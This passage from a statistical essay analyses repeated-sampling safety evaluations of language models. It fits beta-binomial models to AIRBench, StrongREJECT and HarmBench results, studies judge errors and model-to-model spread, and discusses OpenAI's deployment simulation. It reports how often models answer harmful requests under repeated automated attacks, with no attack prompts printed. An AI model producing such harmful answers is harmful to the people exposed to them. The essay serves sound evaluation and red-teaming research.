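In Okui and Yanagi's simulations, corrected coverage at 96 observations is close to the benchmark's. In the simulations here, it rises to 90% and then drops sharply. With fewer than 100 samples, a prompt has a raw rate of 1% or less only if it has no failures. The uncorrected share of such prompts therefore falls as the number of samples per prompt, T, increases, and it drops below the true value at about 60 samples. At 100 samples, prompts with one failure also count, so the share jumps to 65%.

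The jackknife's 90% coverage at 24 samples is a coincidence of where the threshold lies. A researcher would recommend the jackknife after simulating only records of 24 samples, but reject it after simulating only records of 96.

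## Experiments that sampled the same prompts many times

For real prompts, an evaluator can get close to the true failure rates by sampling each prompt a hundred times or more, then use the results to check an estimate made from only a few samples per prompt. The few samples may be drawn from the large set or collected in a separate run. A separate run keeps the errors in the two sets independent, but the system may change between runs.

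Sampling each prompt 150 times can test a prediction about the risk over 150 uses, but no finite number of samples can show how many prompts never fail.

### AIRBench with 5 and 150 samples per prompt

Broadwater and Broadwater used all 5,694 prompts in AIRBench, a benchmark whose risk categories come from regulations and company policies. They tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, at a temperature of 0.2, which makes a model's choice of words fairly predictable. GPT-4o mini judged the responses. A response counted as a failure if it contained harmful material or did not properly refuse a harmful task.

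| | Qwen, 5 samples | Qwen, 150 samples | Gemma, 5 samples | Gemma, 150 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure | 4,923 | 4,140 | 5,610 | 5,404 |

The average failure rate was almost the same in both runs, because five samples from each of thousands of prompts already estimate it precisely. But the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma from the short run to the long run. Of the prompts that passed the short run, 790 for Qwen (16.0%) and 214 for Gemma (3.8%) failed at least once during the long run. Broadwater and Broadwater call these hidden failures.

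Seven Qwen prompts and eight Gemma prompts failed in the short run but never in the long one. If we treat the short run as five extra samples, the number of prompts that failed at least once in 155 samples rises to 1,561 for Qwen and 298 for Gemma, so both totals were still growing.

### What the short run could have predicted

The published counts can be used to test whether five samples per prompt can predict the risk across 30 times as many uses. The predictions below were calculated from those counts and do not appear in the paper.

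The true failure rates of the Qwen prompts must differ widely. If every prompt had a true rate of 7.5%, about 1,840 would have failed at least once in five samples. Only 771 did, and they failed 2.8 times out of five on average. Using the raw rates as estimates of the true rates is no better than assuming a single rate, because it implies that the other 4,923 prompts never fail and that the number with at least one failure would still be 771 after 150 samples.

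The average failure rate and the number of failing prompts are consistent with a very wide range of long-run results. At one extreme, 14% of prompts fail 54% of the time and the rest never fail, so 787 prompts would have failed at least once after 150 samples each. At the other, 6% of prompts always fail and the rest fail 1.7% of the time, so 5,268 would have. The numbers of prompts that failed once, twice and so on would narrow this range, but Broadwater and Broadwater do not publish them.

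Assuming a beta distribution narrows the range to a single estimate. For Qwen, a beta distribution with a = 0.044 and b = 0.546 matches both the average and the share of failing prompts. It predicts 1,456 failing prompts after 150 samples, compared with the actual number of 1,554.

The same calculation works for StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Broadwater and Broadwater sampled Qwen's response to each request five times, then added 20 more samples. They did this with and without a system prompt asking the model to be careful, and labelled the responses using both their own safety categories and StrongREJECT's official scoring.

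| Test | Prompts failing in 5 samples | Total samples | Beta prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRBench, Qwen | 771 | 150 | 1,456 | 1,554 |
| AIRBench, Gemma | 84 | 150 | 210 | 290 |
| StrongREJECT, safety prompt, safety categories | 4 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT, safety prompt, official scoring | 8 | 25 | 14 | 16 |
| StrongREJECT, no safety prompt, safety categories | 36 | 25 | 54 | 57 |
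| StrongREJECT, no safety prompt, official scoring | 34 | 25 | 49 | 50 |

The StrongREJECT predictions are all close, although these tests are small and extrapolate only fivefold. The AIRBench predictions are too low by 6% for Qwen and 28% for Gemma. If the beta model were right and the prompts independent, the prediction errors would have a standard deviation of roughly 40 prompts for Qwen and 25 for Gemma. The actual errors, 98 and 80 prompts, are two and three times as large, so chance probably does not explain both. A zero-inflated beta model, which adds prompts that never fail, would generally lower the predictions further.

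The same Qwen data are good enough to estimate the variance of the true rates. Under the fitted beta distribution, the true rates have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, and noise makes up only 11% of the variance of the five-sample raw rates (a reliability of 89%). The fit also implies that the prompts that passed the short run have an average true rate of only 0.8%. Differences among such low rates barely affect the variance, but they largely determine how many more prompts fail in the long run.

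The eight Gemma prompts that failed only in the short run suggest why the Gemma prediction was so far off. The fitted beta distribution predicts about one such prompt. If instead 77 prompts failed often enough to show up in both runs, and each of the remaining prompts failed once in 4,000 responses on average, we would expect 84 failing prompts after five samples, 284 after 150, and seven that fail only in the short run. All three numbers are close to the observed ones. For Qwen, the fitted beta distribution predicts six prompts that fail only in the short run, and there were seven, so the fit doesn't need a small failure rate added for the remaining prompts.

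Eight prompts are weak evidence for a particular shape. A change on the provider's servers between the two runs could also explain the results, and Broadwater and Broadwater did not record the server-side model version or hardware.

### Ranking prompts that have not failed yet

A binomial mixture assigns the same posterior distribution to every prompt with no failures in five samples. Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether the text of these prompts could distinguish them. They trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict short-run failures from 1,024 numbers that represent a prompt's meaning and 35 simple features such as length and readability. They scored each prompt with a model trained without any prompts of the same intent. They ranked the prompts that had passed the short run and counted the hidden failures in the top tenth.

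| Ranking method | Qwen, hidden failures among top 493 | Gemma, hidden failures among top 561 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 79 | 21 |
| Decision trees, meaning and text features | 201 | 40 |
| Decision trees, all features | 198 | 44 |
| Similarity to prompts that failed | 190 | 36 |
| Logistic regression, meaning and text features | 129 | 33 |
| Longest prompts first | 65 | 35 |

The main ranking found 2.54 times as many hidden failures as random selection for Qwen (95% interval 2.30 to 2.81) and 1.87 times as many for Gemma (1.34 to 2.36). Simply looking for prompts similar to those that had already failed worked almost as well. The best features differed between the models. The paper presents its comparison of 17 rankings as exploratory, and StrongREJECT had too few hidden failures to confirm the result.

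Prompts with identical counts therefore have different true rates, and the differences are partly predictable. An evaluator could use this to improve the estimated rate distribution, for instance by letting its average depend on the prompt's topic. But the top tenth of the ranking contained only a quarter of Qwen's hidden failures, while a perfect ranking would have put 62% of them there. The ranking is also based only on prompts that failed within five samples, so it will miss very rare failures if their causes differ from those of common ones.

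### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng and colleagues tested extrapolation from many more attempts per request, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another safety benchmark. They measured the share of requests that a model answered harmfully at least once in 1,000 attempts, and tried to predict this share from 100 attempts per request. They ran 12 tests, one for each combination of three automated testing methods, two target models and two judges. The wording of a request could change between attempts, so a request's true failure rate is an average over wordings as well as responses.

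Treating the raw rates as true gave an average error of 12.0 percentage points. The beta-binomial fit, anchored to the share of requests with no harmful answer in the first 100 attempts, had an average error of 1.66 points. The paper's abstract gives this figure, which matches the average of the 12 published errors, but the introduction gives 1.25.

This is a large improvement, but half of the tests were easy because the true share was above 97%. In the worst case, the fit predicted 82.5% when the true share was 88.6%, so it overestimated the share of requests that survived all 1,000 attempts by about half (17.5% instead of 11.4%). Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The AIRBench predictions were also too low, so a single beta distribution may tend to understate long-run risk.

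The average error rose fairly slowly as the number of requests fell. It was 1.7 points when the model was fitted to all 159 requests, 2.1 with 80, and 2.9 with 40. The number of attempts per request also affected the error, which was 2.3 points with 50 attempts and 1.3 with 200 when all 159 requests were used.

Feng and colleagues also found that, on GPT-4.1 mini, one testing method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the 15th. The average failure rate alone could not have predicted this, because a method that succeeds often on a few requests has a high average, but one that succeeds occasionally on many requests catches up over repeated attempts.

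Schaeffer and colleagues explain the shape of such curves using data from earlier studies. The data cover several models' responses to the 159 HarmBench requests and Pythia models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. For each request or problem, the chance of no success in k attempts fell exponentially with k, as expected if attempts are independent. The average of this chance over all requests or problems usually fell much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^(−a).

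The slow decline comes from the lower tail of the rate distribution, as their theorem implies. After k attempts, the units still without a success are mostly those with true rates below about 1/k.

Llama 3 8B was the one model that did not follow the pattern. It gave a harmful answer to every HarmBench request within the attempts allowed, so the benchmark contained no requests with extremely low rates for this model, and the share without a harmful answer fell faster than any power of k. The power law depends on both the model and the set of prompts. It must eventually stop holding for any finite set in which every prompt can fail, because after enough attempts only the prompt with the lowest failure rate matters.

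Schaeffer and colleagues also used both methods from their simulations to estimate the exponent a from these data. The two estimates agreed closely for the mathematics problems and less closely for the harmful requests. The agreement is only mild evidence that the estimates are accurate, since both used the same samples and nobody knows the true exponent.

According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), their method of fitting a distribution sorts the raw rates into bins and chooses a beta distribution that puts the right share of units in each bin. With few samples, noise moves many units into the wrong bin, and the method doesn't account for this noise as a binomial mixture would.

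Wang replaces the single beta distribution with one that has a point mass at zero, and Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, uses one with a log-normal tail. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a weighted mixture of several beta distributions, which can describe separate groups of safe and dangerous prompts and gives a simple formula for the average chance of k successes in a row. But a mixture of two betas has five free parameters. With five samples per prompt, the data are the shares of prompts with each count from 0 to 5, and only five of these six shares are free because they sum to one. The mixture could therefore often match the counts almost exactly, which would leave no data to check it against.

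### Temperature and the definition of failure

A rate distribution also depends on how the evaluator runs the model. Wang measured this by comparing pairs of models at two temperatures on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. The total variance in the difference between two models' results was about the same at both temperatures, but most of it came from random sampling at 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2.

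With one sample per prompt, a model's true variance, Var(p), and its sampling noise add up to m(1 − m), where m is its average rate. A lower temperature pushes true rates towards 0 or 1, which reduces the sampling noise. If the average stays the same, so does the total, and Var(p) must rise by as much as the noise falls. Models tested at a low temperature therefore tend to have a larger true spread, and that spread does not apply to users who run the model at a higher temperature.

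Wang also found that a beta distribution with a = m and b = 1 − m fits the accuracy of questions well when models of similar ability are pooled. The earlier example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 has this form. In any distribution of this form, exactly half of the variance of a single outcome comes from differences between questions. In the AIRBench fits, the share is 63% for Qwen and 48% for Gemma, so safety prompts and test questions may be similar in this way, although Wang's data only measure whether answers were correct.

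Differences between two models are much harder to measure. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error due to differences between questions was typically less than half the standard error due to sampling. For two versions of a software-engineering model trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth, so the variance due to sampling was about 36 times the variance due to real differences between questions. With five samples per question from each version, reliability would be about 12%, and an evaluator would learn little about which questions had changed.

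*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* tested four models on about 90 AIRBench prompts. It first took three samples per prompt at temperature zero, then 100 at zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Three of the models had similar average failure rates at all three temperatures, but GPT-OSS 20B's rate fell from about 8% at zero to 3% at 0.8. That paper and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* both report a preliminary test of Gemma on other prompts, with 100 samples per prompt, in which the rate rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0. A higher temperature can therefore raise or lower the average failure rate.

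The definition of failure mattered more than temperature. The table gives average failure rates over 100 samples per prompt at temperature zero.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3n E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures after 100 samples than after three, as expected. Deeper sampling cannot fully explain the gap between good scores with three samples and high failure rates with 100, though the paper presents the gap as an effect of it. With three samples, Gemma scored 0.978 on a scale where a clear refusal scores 1, a response without a clear refusal scores 0.5, and harmful or incoherent text scores 0. The label shares from the 100-sample run imply a score of 0.876 on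 the same scale and prompts.

More samples make an average more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it, and this drop is about five times the largest standard error that sampling could produce. GPT-OSS shows a similar drop, from 0.989 to 0.924. Something other than the number of samples probably differed between the two stages, such as how the judge's labels became scores. But the average on AIRBench barely moved between 5 and 150 samples. Comparing averages is a useful check on experiments like these, because a shift is a sign that the two runs measured different things.

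The paper also reports that failure rates stabilise after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Averages may stabilise by then, but a prompt with a true failure rate of 1% has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 50 samples, so the lower tail of the distribution is still very uncertain.

### Judge errors that repeat on the same prompt

All these experiments treat the judge's label as the outcome. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge catches and f the share of acceptable responses that the judge wrongly flags. A prompt with true rate p then has a measured rate of

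f + (s − f) × p

If s and f are the same for every prompt, the measured spread equals the true spread multiplied by s − f. But if f varies between prompts, the measured rates differ even where the true rates do not. Suppose no prompt ever fails, but the judge flags half of the responses to one prompt in ten and none of the others. The measured failure rates then average 5% and have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. More samples per prompt only make the estimate of this false spread more precise, and neither the jackknife nor a binomial mixture can remove it.

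Judges do make errors of this kind. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges' accuracy differed significantly between individual harmful requests and between topics. For plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the HarmBench judge's accuracy was as low as 45%. A judge that misclassifies a model's usual answer to a request will probably do so each time the model repeats that answer.

Broadwater and Broadwater checked their judge against 200 AIRBench responses that one of them had labelled without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on 80.0%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.598. The published figures imply the following counts:

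| | Human: failure | Human: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: failure | 73 | 17 |
| Judge: acceptable | 23 | 87 |

In this sample, s is 76% and f is 16%. If these rates applied to every prompt, the measured standard deviation would be 60% of the true one (s − f = 0.60). They can't apply to the whole benchmark, because if the judge flagged 16% of acceptable responses, the measured failure rate would be at least 16%, and it was 7.5% for Qwen and 0.63% for Gemma. The 200 responses can't be a simple random sample either, because the judge flagged 45% of them but only about 4% of all responses.

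The failures that the judge missed may matter more. Human labelers marked 23 of the 110 responses that the judge accepted (21%) as failures. If the same share applied to all accepted responses, the average failure rate would be about 25% for Qwen and 21% for Gemma. These figures could be far too high, because the sample may have included unusually difficult responses. Still, the possible error from missed failures is much larger than the sampling error in the averages. The validation also does not show whether missed failures cluster on particular prompts.

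The count of hidden failures is especially sensitive to false alarms, because one flagged response in 150 makes a prompt count as failing. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 4,000 at random would produce about 206 hidden failures among the 5,610 Gemma prompts that passed the short run, close to the 214 the experiment found. The tiny shared failure rate that fits the Gemma counts could therefore be the judge's error rate instead of the model's failure rate. But random false alarms would not explain why the text-based ranking worked for Gemma, so some hidden failures are probably real, or else the judge's errors also depend on the prompt's content.

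The choice of judge also affects long-run predictions. In tests by Feng and colleagues, changing the judge but not the model or testing method changed the true share at 1,000 attempts by 4.1 percentage points on average and by 9.6 in one case, compared with a statistical prediction error of 1.66 points.

Asking the same judge model to label a response again does little to reveal errors it makes consistently. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) obtained three judgments of each response from one judge model, using the same rubric but differently worded instructions. The average kappa between the judgments was 0.747, but the paper cautions that all three may share systematic errors. A different judge is a better check, though high raw agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. On StrongREJECT with the safety prompt, the two judges agreed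 on 98.8% of responses, but kappa was 0.387.

Evaluators can measure how often a judge's errors repeat within a prompt by having people label two randomly chosen responses to each of several hundred prompts. They score each response 1 if the judge raised a false alarm, −1 if it missed a failure and 0 if it was correct. If the judge's errors don't depend on the prompt, the two scores will be uncorrelated across prompts. A positive covariance estimates how much the judge's average error varies between prompts, just as two samples per prompt are enough to estimate the variance of true rates. People also make labeling errors, so a different person should label each response independently.

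## Spread across models and deployed systems

An evaluator usually has thousands of units with only a few samples each when the units are prompts, but few units with many samples each when the units are models. For example, a leaderboard may cover 10 to 50 models, each tested on hundreds or thousands of prompts. T is then the number of prompts per model, and p is a model's chance of failing on a random prompt.

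Sampling noise is a minor problem when each model answers many prompts. Suppose the true failure rates of models average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If each model answers 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, the noise in its measured rate has a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, and reliability is 94%. The corrections in the earlier sections would hardly change the result, but results from 20 models may still be a poor guide to other models.

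### What 20 models can show

Suppose an evaluator knows the true failure rates of 20 models exactly. The models come from a population split equally between a safer group and a riskier group. True rates are normally distributed in each group, with means of 16% and 24% respectively and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The whole population has a standard deviation of 5 points, and its density has two peaks with a dip between them about a fifth lower than the peaks.

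The rule of thumb used earlier gives a bandwidth of 2.9 points, which is wide enough to merge the groups, so on average the density curve has a single peak. Halving the bandwidth brings back a dip of about 9% on average. But the curve's standard error at the midpoint is then a third of its height there, so the evaluator could not tell such a dip from chance.

The share of models whose failure rate exceeds a tolerable threshold is just as uncertain. If one model in ten exceeds it, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 sampled models does. If two of the 20 do, an exact 95% confidence interval for the share among all models runs from 1.2% to 32%.

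A variance is easier to justify because it requires no choice of bandwidth, is almost unbiased after the noise correction, and has uncertainty that a single interval can show. If the true rates are roughly normal, the interval for the standard deviation comes from the chi-squared distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. The table assumes an observed standard deviation of 5 points and independent models.

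| Number of models | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1 to 12.3 points |
| 10 | 3.4 to 9.1 points |
| 20 | 3.8 to 7.3 points |
| 50 | 4.2 to 6.2 points |

With 20 models, the evaluator can say that the models differ and roughly by how much. If a few models are far worse than the rest, these intervals are too narrow. When the true rates follow an exponential distribution, the standard error of the variance is about twice as large as when they follow a normal one. Plotting the 20 rates as separate points, without a curve, would at least show whether one model dominates the result.

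More prompts per model would not make the variance estimate much more precise. With a budget of 20,000 responses, the estimate would be most precise with about 63 prompts on each of 317 models, but evaluators rarely have that many models to test.

### Models from the same developer

The intervals also assume that the models are independent draws from a population. Models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, so their failure rates are probably similar. Suppose the 20 models come from four developers, five from each, and the true rates of two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.8. The variance among the 20 is then 17% too low on average and only about as precise as a variance from six independent models, so the first row of the table is a better guide than the third.

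In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten small language models to find 95 known security vulnerabilities in open-source software, and ran each model four times. If a failure is a vulnerability that a model missed in all four runs, failure rates ranged from 32% to 60% when the models also received a generated briefing on the code. The published counts give a standard deviation of 9.4 points across models. Subtracting the most noise that a random choice of 95 vulnerabilities could have added lowers it to 8.0. If the ten models are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the uncorrected standard deviation is 6.5 to 17 points, which is much wider than the 1.4-point correction.

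Even that interval is probably too narrow, because five of the ten models come from OpenAI and two from Google, and all ten used the same surrounding software and the same judge. Simecek and colleagues warn that they compared ten configurations of one analyser, not ten independent products. The standard deviation was almost the same without the briefing, at 9.2 points. This suggests that the differences among these ten models are stable, but it adds no information about other models.

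### A model's rate depends on the prompts

A model's failure rate depends on the prompts used to test it. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings differ substantially between subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The spread of failure rates across models therefore also depends on the mix of subjects.

Repeated runs of the same prompt add little information about the other prompts in the pool. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two sets of instructions. They estimated the variance between problems using the noise correction described earlier. For the median model, differences between problems accounted for 74% of the variance of a single run's outcome. By the usual formula for correlated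 samples, five runs on each of the 99 problems (495 in total) give about as much information as 125 runs on separate problems.

Treating all 495 runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems. For the score on these 99 problems, the same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary. Intervals that allowed for new problems could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, though the top and bottom models may still be far apart.

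Prompt wording also affects scores. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on three benchmarks, varying the wording and format of prompts without changing their meaning. Scores varied so much that the ranges for different models often overlapped, and the choice of wording could have favoured one model or another. If a wording affects models differently, an evaluator who uses only that wording will mistake its effects for lasting differences between models. More questions in the same wording will not remove this false spread. To remove it, the evaluator can use two randomly chosen wordings and calculate the covariance of the two sets of scores across models, just as the covariance between half records removes sampling noise.

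Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that confidence intervals based on the normal approximation understate uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. With so few questions, noise in each model's score again matters when estimating the spread across models.

### Ability, difficulty and extra variation

Models usually answer the same tasks, so an analyst can estimate how able each model is and how hard each task is at the same time. The Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory, does this with one number for each:

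log odds of success = ability of the model − difficulty of the task

Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, fitted a Bayesian version to repeated runs on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, which tests agents on tasks that require software tools. They then replaced the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial, which lets the success rate for each pair of a model and a task vary around the value predicted from the model's ability and the task's difficulty. The parameter κ controls how closely the rate stays to that value, and the correlation between two runs of the same pair is 1/(κ + 1).

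The beta-binomial version fitted both benchmarks much better, which Buran and Čadek take as evidence of high overdispersion, meaning more variation than the binomial distribution allows. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

Both results follow from the extension, which leaves the average success rate for a given ability and difficulty unchanged but makes repeated runs of the same pair add less new information. The order of the models therefore barely moves, but the standard error of a pair's raw rate grows by a factor of √(1 + (T − 1)/(κ + 1)), where T is the number of runs per pair.

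*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (Simecek, Cadek and Buran, 2026) tested 50 models on 50 software vulnerabilities, with ten runs per pair, and estimated κ at about 6.8. That implies a correlation of 0.13 and standard errors 47% larger than under a binomial model. The study deliberately used vulnerabilities that models detected on some runs and missed on others, so this value may not apply to other benchmarks. *HoF-Bench* used less selective data, and there too the beta-binomial version predicted held-out results much better than the binomial one.

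A beta-binomial distribution makes repeated runs of a pair agree more often than a binomial distribution does, though overdispersion is easy to misread as inconsistency between runs. Simecek and colleagues correctly write that the runs are more correlated than the binomial distribution allows, but elsewhere they write that a smaller κ means repeated runs agree less than independent coin flips would.

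A likely reason is that some models are unusually good or bad at particular tasks. A model might know one programming language much better than its overall ability suggests, and the Rasch model has no term for this. Runs could then be independent, with each model-task pair having its own true rate. But as with prompts, a shared server fault would produce the same counts. If the runs are independent, binomial intervals are correct for a model's average score on these tasks, and an evaluator needs the wider intervals only for other tasks of similar difficulty.

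The ranking's stability also does not show that it is right, since both versions of the model share most of their assumptions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting item response models under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed. This is a particular problem for estimating the shape of the distribution across AI models, because a method that assumes a normal distribution cannot also test that assumption with 20 models.

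### Where to spend samples

Generalizability theory, another method from psychological testing, splits the variance of a score among all the conditions an evaluator could have chosen differently. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied it to safety labels. The data were 141 prompt-response pairs, with responses from four models. Three judge models each labelled every pair eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, giving 50,760 labels.

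Disagreement between judges about which particular responses were safe was the largest component, at 44% of the variance. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. These shares depend on the method of analysis and on the judges. Modeling the log odds raised the share for disagreement from 44% to 87%. In a separate comparison, that share was 61% with three closed frontier models as judges and 28% with three open-weight models.

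Messing advises adding items or judges before repeats. Compared with a single judge and a single wording, three of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and all eight repeats as well would reduce it by only 3% more, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, where answers are objectively right or wrong, questions were the largest component, so Messing would add questions first and then wordings.

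A small pilot is enough to find the largest component. Messing suggests at least 30 items, two wordings and three repeats, which comes to about 180 calls. For accurate confidence intervals, Messing also suggests using at least two judges on some of the items.

The repeats in the safety data were repeated judgments of a fixed response, so they contain no information about how a tested model's responses vary. For that, Zhou and colleagues give a formula. If a new prompt costs c times as much as another sample from an existing one, the average score is most precise when the number of samples per prompt is

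T = √(c × E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p))

where the averages are over prompts. On their programming problems, this is about 0.53√c. If a prompt costs ten times as much as a sample, the best choice is one or two samples per prompt, and five samples are best only when a prompt costs about 88 times as much.

Both studies aim for a precise average score. An evaluator who wants to estimate the true spread between prompts still needs at least two samples per prompt, regardless of what each sample costs. Zhou and colleagues consider estimating this spread the main reason to repeat runs, and found two or three runs per problem enough for their purposes.

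### Groups of models and domains of use

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluation data, uses hierarchical models to estimate a success rate for each AI model, each domain, such as coding or reasoning, and each subdomain. Luettgau and colleagues expect similar AI models to perform similarly, and an analyst can add a level for model families. But if the data cover four developers, the analyst has only four averages from which to estimate the variance between developers.

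One of their examples shows how much a prior can matter with so few groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The two log odds have a standard deviation of about 1.26. The prior for the standard deviation between domains is half-normal with a scale of 0.1, which makes 1.26 almost impossible. By a rough calculation from the published model, the most likely value after seeing the data is about 0.35. The estimates for the two domains are still accurate because each is based on so many answers, but the estimated spread mostly reflects the prior.

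*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares this approach with simpler ones. On an agent benchmark, it was used to estimate how reasoning effort affects performance. When the amount of data varied, its estimates changed a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability is useful when each run is expensive. But a strong prior also makes estimates stable, so stability alone does not show that they are accurate.

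The average across domains depends on how they are weighted. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes the weights from an operational profile, which describes how often users bring each type of task. Its model, HIP-LLM, estimates the chance that a language model completes the next k tasks without a failure, for a subdomain, a domain or all uses together. It gives subdomains within a domain a shared beta prior and treats domains as independent. Any single prior is open to dispute, so the analyst chooses a range of priors and reports the resulting range of estimates.

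HIP-LLM treats each future task as a new random draw from the profile. If the failure rates are known, the chance of no failure in k tasks is therefore (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the average failure rate over the whole profile, and how much prompts differ no longer matters. In the earlier example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, a user who sends 20 different random prompts has an 88% chance of at least one failure. If each user instead sends one random prompt 20 times, only 31% of users on average see a failure. An evaluator should therefore decide which kind of repeated use matters before estimating the risk.

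HIP-LLM analyses each model separately, and the main examples in *HiBayES* compare a few chosen models or domains. As published, neither framework estimates how failure rates vary across a population of models.

### Deployed systems

There seem to be no published data for estimating how much failure rates vary across deployments. A suitable dataset would give the number of failures and conversations for each of many randomly chosen customers or products. The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 compares successive versions of one developer's models.

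OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by replaying recent user conversations. As OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* explains, researchers remove the old model's response, generate a new one with the candidate model, and count each type of misbehaviour. After release, they measure the same rates in real traffic. The tests covered four GPT-5-series models and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

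For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they saw the production data. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast had the right direction 92% of the time for types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of 11 comparisons involving large changes, the simulated rate was closer to the new rate than the previous model's production rate was. These results are encouraging for forecasting, but the four models are related and were not chosen at random, and four is too few to describe a distribution.

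Sampling noise also matters for rare failures, even with very large samples. To distinguish a 1.5-fold change from chance at the 5% level, an analyst needs about 47 failures in each period. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, this means about 470,000 conversations per period. Noise can make forecasts of whether a rate will rise or fall look more accurate than they are. If the old measured rate was too high by chance, both the forecast and the new measured rate will tend to be lower, even if the true rate never changed.

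Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations. OpenAI found that replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations, also predicted real-world failure rates surprisingly well. Because every model receives the same conversations, this could help outsiders compare models, but not deployments.

Deployments of the same model can have very different failure rates simply because their users differ. Suppose a model fails on 10% of risky requests and 0.1% of ordinary ones. A deployment where 1% of requests are risky has a failure rate of 0.2%, and one where 20% are risky has a rate of 2.1%. The second fails about ten times as often with the same software. To separate the effects of software and users, the evaluator would have to replay the same requests in both deployments.

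A deployment's failure rate can also change over time. An update that raises every deployment's rate by one percentage point leaves the spread unchanged, so sampling even a thousand deployments of one model reveals little about how the next version will behave. Other changes affect only some deployments. An evaluator could measure how much of the spread lasts by sampling the same deployments in two separate months. The noise-corrected variance within a month includes both lasting and temporary differences between deployments, while the covariance between the months includes only the lasting ones.
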